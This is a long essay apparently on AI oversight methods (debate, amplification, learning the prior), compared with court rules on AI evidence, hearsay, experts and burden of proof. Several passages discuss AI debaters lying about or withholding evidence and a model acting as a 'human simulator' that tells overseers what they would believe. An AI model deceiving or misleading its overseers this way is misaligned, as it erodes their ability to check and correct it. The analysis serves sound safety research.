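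The published proposal exempted "simple scientific instruments" such as thermometers and scales, but Law360 reports that commentators widely considered this exemption vague and unnecessary. The revised draft that Furman describes instead exempts facts open to judicial notice, which a court accepts without proof because nobody could reasonably dispute them. The exemption would therefore depend on whether anyone could reasonably dispute a reading, not on the kind of instrument that produced it. This is also the better test for trusted measurements in a debate, because a debater may have good reason to dispute the reading of a thermometer that has hung in the sun, even though everybody trusts thermometers in general.

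The revised draft would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the AI system reliably produced its output. In exceptional cases, the party could rely on other proof, such as convincing validation tests. The note that goes with the draft suggests that a judge consider

- whether the training data represent the kind of people in the case;
- whether anyone has validated the system in similar circumstances;
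- which records the system keeps, and whether someone can reproduce its output;
- whether evaluators independent of the developer have tested it;
- whether the other side knows enough about how it works to challenge it.

According to the note, a judge should usually find a system's reliability unproven if nobody can explain how it reached its result. An expert could overcome this by describing how the system learned and showing that it has a low error rate. An overseer of debate can likewise try to understand how an AI model reaches its answers or test how often they are right.

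The proposal has stalled. In May 2026 the committee decided not to seek new comments on the revised draft until technology experts had examined it, and in June the body above it also took no action. Panels of experts discussed the rule in Boston on 15 October, and Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026) reports that they struggled to distinguish AI-generated conclusions from the ordinary use of software. On 3 November, Overley's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (2026) reported that officials were "inching toward mothballing the prominent project". Ontario has gone further, and Legal 500's *New Civil Procedure Rules For AI-Generated Evidence Arriving Soon* (2026) reports that its civil rules committee has sent the Attorney General a proposal that would make parties disclose the AI system they used, its training methods and their prompts.

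Forged recordings raise a separate problem, because the party that offers one denies using AI. Furman's committee has a working draft of a two-step rule. A party that calls a video a fake must first present enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that it is fake. The other side must then show that the video is more likely than not genuine. The committee does not think the rule is necessary yet, partly because only 15 of 931 surveyed judges had dealt with an alleged deepfake.

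The first step in this draft, requiring a reason, prevents a tactic that would also work in debate. If saying "forgery" were enough to force an inquiry, a party could delay a trial by challenging every video, and a dishonest debater could make the judge have every document checked. But the requirement also blocks challenges from honest debaters who suspect a forgery and have never seen the original. The draft's note also discusses the "liar's dividend", the benefit to people denying something true when others come to think that no evidence can be trusted. Judges can already exclude general arguments of this kind. In one case the note cites, a defendant wanted to show the jury how easy it is to fake a text message, with no sign that anyone had faked the messages in his case, and an appeals court agreed that the trial judge could refuse.

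### Questioning the witness

Once a court admits evidence, the main way to attack it is to question the witness. The Daubert decision, as quoted in Ballotpedia's *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals, Inc*, lists vigorous cross-examination, contrary evidence and careful instructions to the jury as the "traditional and appropriate means of attacking shaky but admissible evidence".

Courts rely so heavily on cross-examination that they usually refuse to admit hearsay, a witness's report of what somebody else said, because the other side cannot question the absent person. The rule has many exceptions, including one for records that a business keeps routinely. In the bridge dispute, the archived rust report might qualify for that exception, but the chemist would probably have to come to court and answer questions about the formula.

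The restriction is even stricter in criminal trials. In *Smith v. Arizona* (2024), a forensic expert told the jury what another analyst had recorded about a drug test. The Supreme Court held that this violated the defendant's right to confront witnesses, even if it was supposedly offered only to explain the expert's own opinion. Furman reports that lower courts disagree about whether an expert may still rely on another analyst's report without mentioning it.

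A strict hearsay rule would exclude most of the evidence in an AI debate about external claims, because almost everything a debater knows about the world comes from texts whose writers nobody in the debate can question. If two debaters dispute what a chemist said, the judge has only their two accounts and cannot ask the chemist.

Furman's committee and Bellin disagree about whether hearsay law should apply to AI output. The committee thinks the hearsay rule probably does not fit, because the rule's remedy is cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine an AI process. Bellin proposes extending the definition of hearsay to AI statements. He argues that the law already has a way of deciding when to trust the words of other people, whom he calls "the most complex machines of all". Courts could still admit some AI statements under his proposal, because the hearsay framework separates reports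 that a court should admit from those it should exclude.

The disagreement depends partly on which AI systems one has in mind. A face-matching program returns a score and cannot answer questions about it, but a language model can, and cross-examination in debate makes use of this. A human witness can adjust the story to fit what the lawyer has already asked, while a fresh copy of a debater cannot because it has not seen the earlier questions. However, the model's answers may not describe how it reached its conclusion, and questions will expose a lie only if the model contradicts itself or something the judge can check.

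Judges can also instruct juries on how to weigh evidence that they cannot probe. The note on the draft rule suggests that judges warn jurors not to assume something is reliable "simply because it was produced by a machine". The wording may matter. Irving and colleagues cite research in which people scored higher on science tests when instructions directed their attention to what is known instead of what they themselves believe.

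### One expert or two

In most US trials, each side picks its own experts, so an expert's support for a claim is weak evidence for it. Suppose 10 per cent of the specialists in a field think a manufacturer's coating lasts twenty years. If the manufacturer consults 20 specialists at random, it has an 88 per cent chance of finding at least one who thinks so. The jury then sees one expert on each side and may conclude that the field is evenly divided when it is split nine to one.

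The side that pays may also influence what an expert writes. Scarinci Hollenbeck's *How Expert Witness AI Use Ends Up In Discovery* (2026) describes a lawsuit over a deadly explosion at a Houston factory, in which the manufacturer 3M hired an engineer to assess its conduct. During his pre-trial questioning, the other side obtained about 350 pages of his exchanges with ChatGPT, including his request to "show how 3M is 0% at fault". The jury put 30 per cent of the fault on 3M in a verdict of 61.5 million dollars. The request gave the jurors evidence they could understand without knowing any engineering, though it does not prove that he would have given another client a different opinion, and one case cannot show how common such behaviour is.

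Whether US courts will generally require this kind of disclosure is unsettled. According to Scarinci Hollenbeck, a federal magistrate judge in a case against Shell ordered an expert to hand over her AI prompts, reasoning that an expert's method is a proper subject of inquiry. The order is on hold until the district judge reviews it. In AI debate, the developers write the instructions themselves and can easily show them to the judge. They can also give both debaters the same instructions, except for the answer each must defend, so that neither has a sponsor the other lacks.

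Debate still has the selection problem, because two copies of one model always present the judge with one voice for each side, even if the model would give the same answer 99 times in 100 when asked without a debate. Where a question has a scientific consensus, the judge could instead ask what most specialists believe, as the Frye test did for methods. A layperson can often find this in surveys or review articles without following the science. But agreement may come from a few shared sources, as Goldman warned, and many external claims have no consensus to look up. For example, chemists may broadly agree on how salt water damages steel without having any collective opinion on the figure in one manufacturer's archive.

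A court can also appoint its own expert, though federal judges in the United States seldom use this power, which they have under Rule 706. An appointed expert works for neither side, but jurors who defer to that expert will be right only as often as the expert is. Adding a third, supposedly neutral model to an AI debate has the same limit, and if that model was trained on the same data as the debaters, it will probably make the same mistakes.

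Economists have also asked why a court would use partisans when it could pay one neutral investigator. One reason is that partisans may search harder. Suppose that evidence in favour of the coating exists half the time, that evidence against it exists half the time, independently, and that finding either takes work the court cannot observe. The court can then pay only according to the result. If an investigator earns a bonus for evidence that leads to a clear decision, and has already found evidence in favour, further work can only reduce the pay, because evidence against would leave the matter open again. The investigator stops, and half the time the court misses evidence against the coating. If instead one advocate earns a bonus when the court approves the coating, and another when the court rejects it, both have a reason to keep looking.

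Advocates also have a reason to hide evidence that hurts their case, so the arrangement works only if their opponents can find it too. In US civil cases, each side can demand relevant documents from the other before trial. This process, called discovery, is how the engineer's exchanges with ChatGPT became public, and it would probably also bring out the rust report. The usual rules of debate include no such right, so if Alice has read the report and Bob has not, she does not have to show it to him.

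Australian courts popularised "hot-tubbing", a way of hearing experts that comes closer to debate. The opposing experts usually meet before the trial and write a joint statement of where they agree and disagree. They then testify together, answer the judge's questions and respond to each other directly. The joint statement serves the same purpose as the concessions in Barnes and colleagues' debates.

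If experts disagree about how to interpret a test, narrowing their dispute may bring the judge close to an answer. If they disagree about what a gauge showed, they can only narrow the dispute to the reading, and someone still has to produce the gauge. Trials also have rules that make it risky to invent a reading, whereas debate training has to create that risk through rewards.

### Punishing false testimony

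A witness who lies under oath in a US federal court can face up to five years in prison. But a witness commits perjury only by stating something they do not believe, so an expert who is sincerely wrong commits no crime. Prosecutors rarely have good evidence of what an expert believed, and an expert can describe almost any conclusion as an opinion.

One US statute avoids part of this difficulty. If a witness makes two statements under oath that cannot both be true, prosecutors may charge the witness without saying which of them is false. A similar rule would suit external claims in debate, because a judge who has never seen the gauge can still notice that one copy of Alice reported a coating thickness of 310 micrometres and another reported 130. Copies of a model may also contradict each other because the model does not know the answer, so the rule should allow a debater to say that it is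 unsure. A debater trained only to avoid contradictions could learn to tell the same false story every time.

A court can punish a witness for lying without changing its verdict. The witness faces a separate trial, and the jury in the first one may still find for the side that called the witness. Debate uses a single reward both to punish lies and to decide the question. Irving and colleagues would have the judge punish misleading statements that the opponent exposes, even if the result no longer answers the original question. If Alice lies about the gauge but is right that the coating will last, she loses, and anyone who takes the verdict as an answer about the coating will wrongly conclude that it won't last. Developers who use debate verdicts as answers as well as rewards would therefore need to record why a debater lost.

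### When the evidence does not settle the question

Courts must decide cases even when the evidence is inconclusive, and the burden of proof sets in advance who loses when it is. In most civil cases, the person who sues must show that the claim is more likely true than not. If two people dispute how an unseen coin landed and neither has any evidence, the one who sued loses. The court has found only that the claim is unproven, not that the coin landed the other way.

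How sure a court should be depends on the cost of each kind of mistake. William Blackstone, an English jurist of the eighteenth century, thought it better that ten guilty people escape than that one innocent person suffer. Taken literally, this makes a wrongful conviction ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal. A court should then convict only if the probability p of guilt satisfies

p × 1 > (1 − p) × 10,

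which means that p must be above 10/11, or about 91 per cent. If both mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50 per cent, the usual civil standard.

Applying a threshold separately to each part of a claim can lead a court to accept a claim that is probably false. Suppose a plaintiff has to prove that the coating was defective and that the defect caused the damage. If each is 60 per cent likely and the two are independent, both pass the civil standard, but the chance that both are true is only 36 per cent. The same happens in a debate if the judge accepts every leaf that seems more likely true than false. To avoid this, the judge has to carry the probabilities up the tree instead of turning each one into a yes or no.

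The burden also tells the judge what to infer when nobody produces any evidence. The reasoning is the same as when Bob declined to demand the corrosion test, except that now either side may hold something back. Suppose the coating is equally likely to be good or bad, and that Alice, who wants the city to buy it, has decisive evidence with probability a, while Bob, who does not, has it with probability b, independently. Each shows it only if it helps. After silence from both, the probability that the coating is good is

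(1 − a) / (2 − a − b).

If Alice works for the manufacturer and has a 90 per cent chance of holding decisive evidence, while Bob has a 50 per cent chance, then silence leaves only a 17 per cent chance that the coating is good. The judge should put the burden on Alice, because she would probably have shown the evidence if it favoured her. The choice has a large effect on how often the verdict is wrong:

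| What happens if nobody shows decisive evidence | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|
| Alice loses | 5% |
| Bob loses | 25% |
| The judge tosses a coin | 15% |

A neutral investigator who found decisive evidence 70 per cent of the time, the average of Alice's and Bob's chances, and otherwise guessed would also be wrong in 15 per cent of cases. So partisans can do better than a neutral investigator if the judge knows which of them is more likely to have the evidence. If the judge gets this backwards, the result is much worse.

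Copies of one model usually have the same evidence, so a and b are equal and the formula gives 50 per cent. The judge then learns nothing from silence. A city could still place the burden on Alice because a failed coating costs more than another coat of the old paint, but that would be a reason for caution, not evidence that the coating is bad. Developers who train on verdicts have to keep caution separate from evidence. If they label every unproven claim "false", the model will learn that the unseen coin landed tails whenever somebody claimed heads.

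Unlike a court, debate can let both sides say that nobody knows, as long as they can defend the admission. In an example from Irving and colleagues, Alice says that Alaska and Bali are too different to compare as places for a holiday, and Bob can beat her by naming an advantage of Bali that no advantage of Alaska offsets. Another of their examples is a board game that may last longer than the debate, which allows, say, 100 moves. Alice says that the game will take too long to resolve, then plays to delay the end while Bob plays to win quickly. Bob shows that she was wrong if he wins within 100 moves, and otherwise she has justified her ignorance.

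If Alice says nobody can tell how the unseen coin landed, Bob wins only by producing evidence, such as a film of it landing. Putting the burden on Bob makes sense because he can prove that evidence exists by showing it, whereas Alice could never prove that no film exists.

This rule makes honest debaters withhold some of what they know. If Alice saw the film before it was destroyed, she may be 90 per cent sure that the coin landed heads but have no proof. Bob can beat the claim "heads" by saying that nobody can tell, so she does better to say the same. The judge then stays at even odds, although one of the debaters knew more. Courts accept the same loss whenever a truthful person has no proof. Debaters could avoid part of this loss by giving probabilities for developers to score later, but that works only for facts that eventually come to light, and the result of this coin toss won't.

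## How does amplification acquire facts that no single human holds?

When the evidence runs out, a court or a debate judge can rule against one side. Amplification has no sides, so when the people in the tree run out of facts, they can admit it, guess, or get more facts from elsewhere.

Suppose the city asks a tree of copies of one engineer whether the new coating will keep the bridge sound for twenty years. The engineer knows that the coating starts out 310 micrometres thick and lets water through once it is thinner than 250 micrometres. One copy works out that the coating can lose 60 micrometres before it leaks, and another divides that by twenty years. Others check the arithmetic and look for causes of wear that the engineer forgot at first. The copies report that the coating will last if it loses less than 3 micrometres a year.

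This is useful, because the city now knows what to measure. But the engineer has never seen wear data for this coating, so no copy has either. If the engineer thinks a wear rate of 2 micrometres a year is as likely as 8, so does every copy, and a million copies together still think the coating is as likely to last seven and a half years as thirty. A million different engineers might do better, because some of them may have used the coating.

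The same limit applies to science. One supporter of amplification has guessed that a tree ten levels deep, in which each person works for a day and asks ten others, could get from no knowledge of calculus to general relativity. That would take billions of working days, and he admits that most people are less optimistic. General relativity predicts that the Sun bends passing starlight by about 1.75 arcseconds, twice the figure from Newton's theory. Even if he is right about the tree, it could only calculate the two numbers, and astronomers had to photograph stars during an eclipse to find out which was correct.

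### A procedure for data that has not arrived

In *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal*, Eliezer Yudkowsky complained that he could not see one concrete set-up in which the scheme works. Part of the argument that followed was about skills that people have but cannot write down. After years of practice, an inspector may judge a weld at a glance. A copy of the inspector that sees only a small fragment of the problem cannot use that skill, because it depends on seeing the whole weld.

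Defenders of amplification concede that the tree would have to relearn the skill from scratch, and that if the skill depends on facts about the world, the tree can relearn it only through contact with the world. But they reply that nobody expected amplification to produce empirical knowledge any other way. They say its purpose is to arrive at a good policy for handling data, one that gives sensible answers whatever data arrive. The engineer's tree, for example, can have a procedure for using wear readings before it receives any.

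Suppose the readings from 1,000 test panels then arrive, and each copy can take in ten numbers. A hundred copies add up ten readings each, ten copies add up those totals, and one copy adds the last ten totals and divides by 1,000. These 111 copies get the same average as a person who read all 1,000.

Finding a pattern is harder. Suppose the painters coated 100 of the panels on damp days and 30 of those failed, a rate of 30 per cent. Of the 900 panels they coated on dry days, 27 failed, a rate of 3 per cent. A copy with ten panels typically sees one damp-day panel and at most one failure, so nothing looks unusual. The copies will find the pattern only if somebody near the top of the tree thinks to ask about the weather. Each copy can then report four counts, and the copies above can add them up.

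Critics doubt that this kind of cooperation extends to research, because a scientist has to keep many half-finished ideas in mind at once. A newcomer who gets a week might spend all of it catching up before handing over to the next newcomer. Defenders answer that a group can divide an idea too. One copy could check whether a theory of wear fits the laboratory readings and another whether it fits the old bridge, while a third proposes theories and asks both. They also argue that anything people can write down formally can be divided this way, because intuition then only speeds up steps that others could do slowly. They leave open whether the most important scientific ideas can be written down formally.

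### How facts get into the tree

*A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*, by the research organisation Ought, describes several designs for such trees. Ought imagines workers who each have 15 minutes and see only a fragment of the task. A worker can ask other workers subquestions, leave notes for a successor, and spend part of a fixed budget of calls.

In the simplest design, each worker can only receive a short question and return a short answer, so no one could tell the first worker what is in a list of a million readings. Ought solves this with pointers, which are labels that stand for data. A worker can pass a pointer on without opening it, or open it and find, for example, the first few sentences of a book and a pointer to the rest. If a worker can read ten pages in 15 minutes, sixty workers can read 600 pages from the manufacturer's archive, although none sees more than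 ten.

In ordinary HCH, a copy can only ask another copy a question and wait for the answer. Strong HCH also lets copies talk to each other directly, ask follow-up questions and use a shared memory. In principle, such a system can carry out any computation that a computer can. This removes limits on reasoning but adds no facts, because the shared memory holds only what somebody has put there. The memory also spreads mistakes, so if one worker copies the rust figure into it as 2 per cent instead of 12, all the others will read 2.

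Amplification gets new facts from searches, documents and instruments. Ought would let workers use Google and Wikipedia as they would a calculator, as long as the information changes slowly compared with the time the tree of workers takes to finish. Workers still have to judge whether those pages are right, which is the same problem as weighing testimony.

Things that change when used are harder to handle. If two workers separately control the same corrosion chamber, each will spoil the other's test. Ought suggests a pointer that nobody can copy. A worker who passes it on loses it, and a worker who uses it gets a new one in return. With such a pointer, two workers could never both plan to use up the archive's single tin of old coating.

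Another of Ought's methods keeps all the observations so far behind one pointer and reruns the whole tree whenever a new observation arrives. To save work, the system can track which answers depended on the changed observation and redo only those. If the archive corrects its rust figure, the workers who used the old figure have to start again, but the calculation of 3 micrometres a year stands. A worker who wrote "the coating lasts if the wear is below 3 micrometres a year" without opening the pointer to the wear data never has to redo that answer, because it holds for any wear data. Such answers are part of the policy that defenders of amplification have in mind.

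Facts can also come from the model's earlier training. Barnes told Filan that developers could train a debating model from scratch, so that it learns about the world only from people's judgments of its claims, or could start with a language model already trained on a large amount of text. The second is much more efficient, and the same choice arises for amplification. If the engineer's assistant learned how salt affects paint during its earlier training, the tree can use a fact that the engineer doesn't know. But the engineer can't check that fact directly, and has to judge the assistant's claim by its record on questions with known answers.

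Whoever asks the question may also supply facts. Suppose a laboratory that has studied the coating for years gives an AI system its unpublished readings, and the system returns a convincing explanation of why the coating lasts. A city that counts this explanation as a second, independent finding makes the same mistake as a judge who counts copied articles as separate evidence, because nobody has taken new readings. The city could check by asking a fresh copy of the system the same question without the laboratory's file. If that copy cannot explain the coating's durability, the facts probably came from the laboratory, and the system contributed only reasoning.

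### Patterns that no short argument supports

The damp-day pattern involved one condition, and a thoughtful engineer would soon have asked about it. If the records list 50 conditions, there are 19,600 sets of three that might matter together. At 111 copies per set and 15 minutes per copy, checking them all takes about 540,000 hours, or 270 working years. Simulated copies might manage that. But a neural network trained on millions of records can pick up patterns that involve thousands of small features, and nobody could list all the combinations.

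Such a network may be right about a bridge for a reason that would not fit into any argument a judge could follow. Barnes gave Filan an example from physics, in which one debater says it is usually better to think about energy than forces for this type of problem. The debater's only reason is that this has worked on many past problems. The other debater says that forces have worked better.

In theory, a debate can settle this by repeated halving, as with the primes, which reduces a million training problems to one in about twenty rounds. But each debater would need to know how the method did on any part of the data that the opponent might choose. Barnes thinks an efficient learner will have discarded those details and kept only the habit. The debaters would also have to repeat the debate every time someone relied on such a habit.

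Barnes and Christiano hypothesise that there are broadly two ways to know something, reasoning in steps and generalising from data, and that debate mostly verifies the first kind of knowledge. They think human experts are justified in being 90 per cent sure far more often than they can write down an argument that would make a layperson 90 per cent sure. They also believe that many important decisions have no argument short or robust enough for debate to check. To supervise a system that makes those decisions, people would need either a restricted type of argument in which debaters can reliably find flaws, or some reason to trust what the model has learned from its data.

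They base this judgement on their work with human debaters, and they did not measure how many decisions are like this. A good track record can justify trust in some of these decisions, but only in cases like those already tested. A network's record on inland bridges is therefore weak evidence about the city's first bridge by the sea.

### Knowledge that nobody can draw out

Christiano calls a more general form of this problem "inaccessible information". Information is accessible if people can check it, by experiment if necessary, or if a model that learned from checkable answers also gives it correctly. For example, a model that learned to predict the next day may also be able to predict the next month. What a colleague will say tomorrow is accessible because anyone can wait and listen. The colleague's thoughts are inaccessible, though a model that predicts the words well probably represents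 something about those thoughts.

*Reply to Paul Christiano on Inaccessible Information* describes a world that has machine learning but not Newton's laws. People there train a model on a few hundred days of planetary positions, and it accurately predicts where the planets will be many days later. Anyone can check those predictions with a telescope. But if the model also produced an explanation of why the planets move as they do, nobody would know how to tell a correct explanation from one that only sounded good. Training it to give plausible explanations could produce the "human simulator" from the research on eliciting latent knowledge, a model that tells people what they would believe.

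Relying only on what people can check means ignoring useful knowledge. A company that made every decision by comparing two versions of something and keeping the one with better numbers would neglect what it could not measure, such as whether its software is easy to maintain and whether its customers still like it. It would lose to a competitor that understood these things. The danger with AI is that systems pursuing easily measured goals, such as making money, could use everything they know, while systems meant to bring people lasting benefit, which is harder to measure, could use only part of it.

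Amplification narrows the gap by giving people more time and help, but the model that imitates the tree will not learn to report knowledge that the tree never produces. Nobody has estimated how much useful knowledge is of this kind, so the argument shows that amplification has a limit but not how soon that limit would matter.

### Learning the prior

In *Learning the prior*, Christiano (2020) proposed a way for human judgement to draw on knowledge from large datasets, and thought it might solve the problem of inaccessible information. Suppose developers have many past questions with known answers, and new questions that matter for planning. They would usually train a model on the past questions and then run it on the new ones. But many rules fit the past answers equally well, and training picks among them by criteria, such as how easy a rule is for training to find, that have little to do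 with what a sensible person would believe.

A "prior" is how plausible each rule seems before anyone looks at the data. Christiano's idea is to replace the network's strange prior with a human one. The developers search for a text z, a set of background notes about how the world works, that makes the following sum as large as possible:

log P_H(z) + Σ log P_H(y_i | x_i, z)

- P_H(z) is how plausible a person finds the notes before seeing the data.
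- x_i is one of the past questions, and y_i is its known answer.
- P_H(y_i | x_i, z) is the probability that a person who takes the notes as true gives to that answer.
- Σ adds up the logarithms over all the past questions.

The result is z\*, the best set of notes. Each person only has to consider one question at a time, or judge the notes without looking at any questions. The computer adds up these judgments, so it can take account of a million past questions, which no human could read. Apart from a term that doesn't depend on the notes z, the sum is the logarithm of the posterior probability that Bayes' rule gives z after seeing the data.

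Barnes (2021), in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA 'Learning the Prior')*, explains the method with photographs of dogs. In the labelled photographs, every husky stands on snow. In the new ones, some stand on grass. An ordinary network may learn that white pixels at the bottom of the picture mean "husky", and so get the huskies on grass wrong. The people who label the photographs know what dogs are but have never learned the breeds. The method then works as follows:

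1. People judge how plausible different guidebooks to dog breeds are, and a model learns to imitate those judgements.
2. People use a guidebook to say how likely a label is for a given photograph, and a model learns to imitate them too.
3. A search looks for the guidebook with the highest total score, while the people keep judging the new guidebooks that the search turns up.
4. People label a random sample of the new photographs with the best guidebook, and a model learns to imitate them and labels the rest.

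In practice, nobody can say whether a guidebook has a one in a thousand or a one in a million chance of being right. Barnes suggests asking people which of two guidebooks is more likely to be right and training on those comparisons.

Generalizing from photographs with snow to photographs with grass is the risky step, and here people do it. The networks only imitate people on the kinds of photographs they were trained on, and developers can check them by asking for more human labels.

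An invented example shows how the terms trade off. Guidebook A describes a husky as a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf, and guidebook B describes it as any dog on snow. People give A a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right and B a 1 in a million chance. They are 95 per cent sure of the right label for each husky photograph when using A and 99 per cent sure when using B, because snow is easier to recognise. Guidebook C repeats A's description and adds that the huskies in this collection all happen to be on snow. People give C a 1 in 10,000 chance of being right and are 99 per cent sure of each husky label when using it.

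| Guidebook | log P_H(z) | Total for 100 husky photographs | Total for 1,000 husky photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: a wolf-like dog | −6.9 | −12.0 | −58.2 |
| B: any dog on snow | −13.8 | −14.8 | −23.9 |
| C: a wolf-like dog, always on snow here | −9.2 | −10.2 | −19.3 |

If the choice is between A and B, human common sense outweighs the data up to about 168 photographs, and the data outweigh it beyond that. A fixed preference for sensible notes can decide between rules that fit the data about equally well, as in Barnes's example, but a large enough dataset will outweigh it if the silly rule fits even slightly better. The search therefore has to find notes like C, which describe the regularity as a fact about the old photographs, so that someone who reads C knows not to rely on snow when they see a husky on grass.

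Richard Ngo asked Barnes why developers couldn't just train a model to predict well and penalise it for suspicious explanations. Barnes replied that nothing would force the explanation to match the model's actual reasoning. In her method, the notes score well only if people who rely on them predict well, so a model can't make up for useless notes by making good predictions itself.

### Notes that are too long to read

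The notes for everything a large model has learned would be much longer than the notes for dog breeds, which might fit in a booklet. Christiano considers a text of trillions of words. Reading just one trillion words at 250 words a minute, without a break, would take about 7,600 years.

Christiano proposes having two models debate what to predict for a question, "assuming that everything in Z is true", where Z is the full text. The debaters quote the relevant passages, and the judge needs to read only those. In amplification, copies of a model would each read part of Z. Another model would produce any word of Z on request, so the whole text would not be stored. Christiano prefers a version in which that model produces a large idea that unpacks into slightly simpler ones, and so on until a person can read them.

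Suppose Alice makes an external claim, that a type of coating wears faster near salt water, and the only support is a pattern across a million inspections. Without notes, the judge would have to go back through the inspections or take her word. With notes, Alice can point to a passage that records the pattern, and the judge can look it up. People and their assistants have already assessed the notes against the data, so later debates don't have to repeat that work. Barnes told Filan that debates would then end either in a step of reasoning or in something that the notes record from the data.

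One reader asked whether this makes amplification safer or only more capable. Barnes thinks the two are hard to separate. Without the notes, an overseer who gets an answer based on a huge dataset can search the whole dataset each time (which is very slow), refuse to use the answer (which wastes what the model knows), or hope that it is right (which is unsafe).

### Why nobody can build it yet

Barnes calls the method more a research proposal than an algorithm. Searching for a better guidebook is one difficulty, because it is harder to tell which small change would improve a text than which tiny adjustments to its numbers would improve a neural network. Christiano and Barnes both suggest that people propose guidebooks or changes to them, and that a model learns to imitate these proposals. This might still be much harder than training a network directly, in which case developers who skip the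 method will have better systems.

Some knowledge may be impossible to put into words. Barnes asks how a blind person could label photographs from written instructions. The instructions would have to explain, pixel by pixel, how to find an edge, then an ear, then a dog. People are in much the same position with protein folding, which neural networks predict well but human senses did not evolve to handle.

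Her alternative is for z to be a neural network with labels describing what its parts do. One part might be labeled as detecting dogs' ears and another as signaling a husky. Somebody could then run the network and see that it found a fluffy coat, pointed ears and a tail. But the network could score just as well on the old photographs if the part labeled "husky" actually detected snow. To catch this, people would have to notice that the network's structure does not fit its labels, for example that the "husky" part reacts when there are no ears or tail. This would require much better tools for understanding the inside of networks.

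Another guidebook would contain only the instruction to copy a certain large network's answers. It would fit the past data extremely well, but people would be back to trusting the network on new questions. Barnes told Filan that the human prior has to count against such a guidebook, so that any notes that explain more of the network's knowledge will beat it. She was not sure how to represent the notes to make this happen. *notes on learning the prior* also treats how to represent these "background models" as the central issue, and describes working through the idea as instructive whether or not it amounts to a plan.

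Christiano was excited about the idea in 2020, though he thought it might fail for deep philosophical reasons. He became more cautious in later replies to readers of *Learning the prior*, where he said he expected the notes to be about as large as the network's parameters and to look a lot like them. He worried that finding such notes that a person can use might be the original problem in another form.

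People may also be poor judges of how plausible the notes are. Ngo objected that humans are bad at assigning probabilities even to simple statements, and that nobody knows how to assign one to a long text whose parts affect each other. Barnes answered that people would have AI assistants and could adopt the network's prior if they thought it was better than theirs. They would then expect the method to do no worse than the alternative, but they could be wrong about which prior is better.

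Even with perfect notes, a model could fail on rare occasions. Suppose developers train the last model on 10,000 human answers and then use it for 100,000 questions of the same kind. If it gives a catastrophic answer one time in 100,000, it has a 90 per cent chance of giving none in training and a 63 per cent chance of giving at least one in use. When a reader raised this problem, Christiano agreed that the method only ensures good answers on average and that developers need something else for rare failures. He thought good answers on average were still worth having, because without the notes overseers would not know enough to tell good behaviour from bad.

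The notes also depend on the data people put in. If every wear reading came from one gauge that reads 60 micrometres too high, the notes will contain the same error. If a second gauge measured some of the same girders, notes that include "the first gauge reads 60 too high" will fit both sets of readings better than notes without it, and the search could find a fault nobody had suspected.
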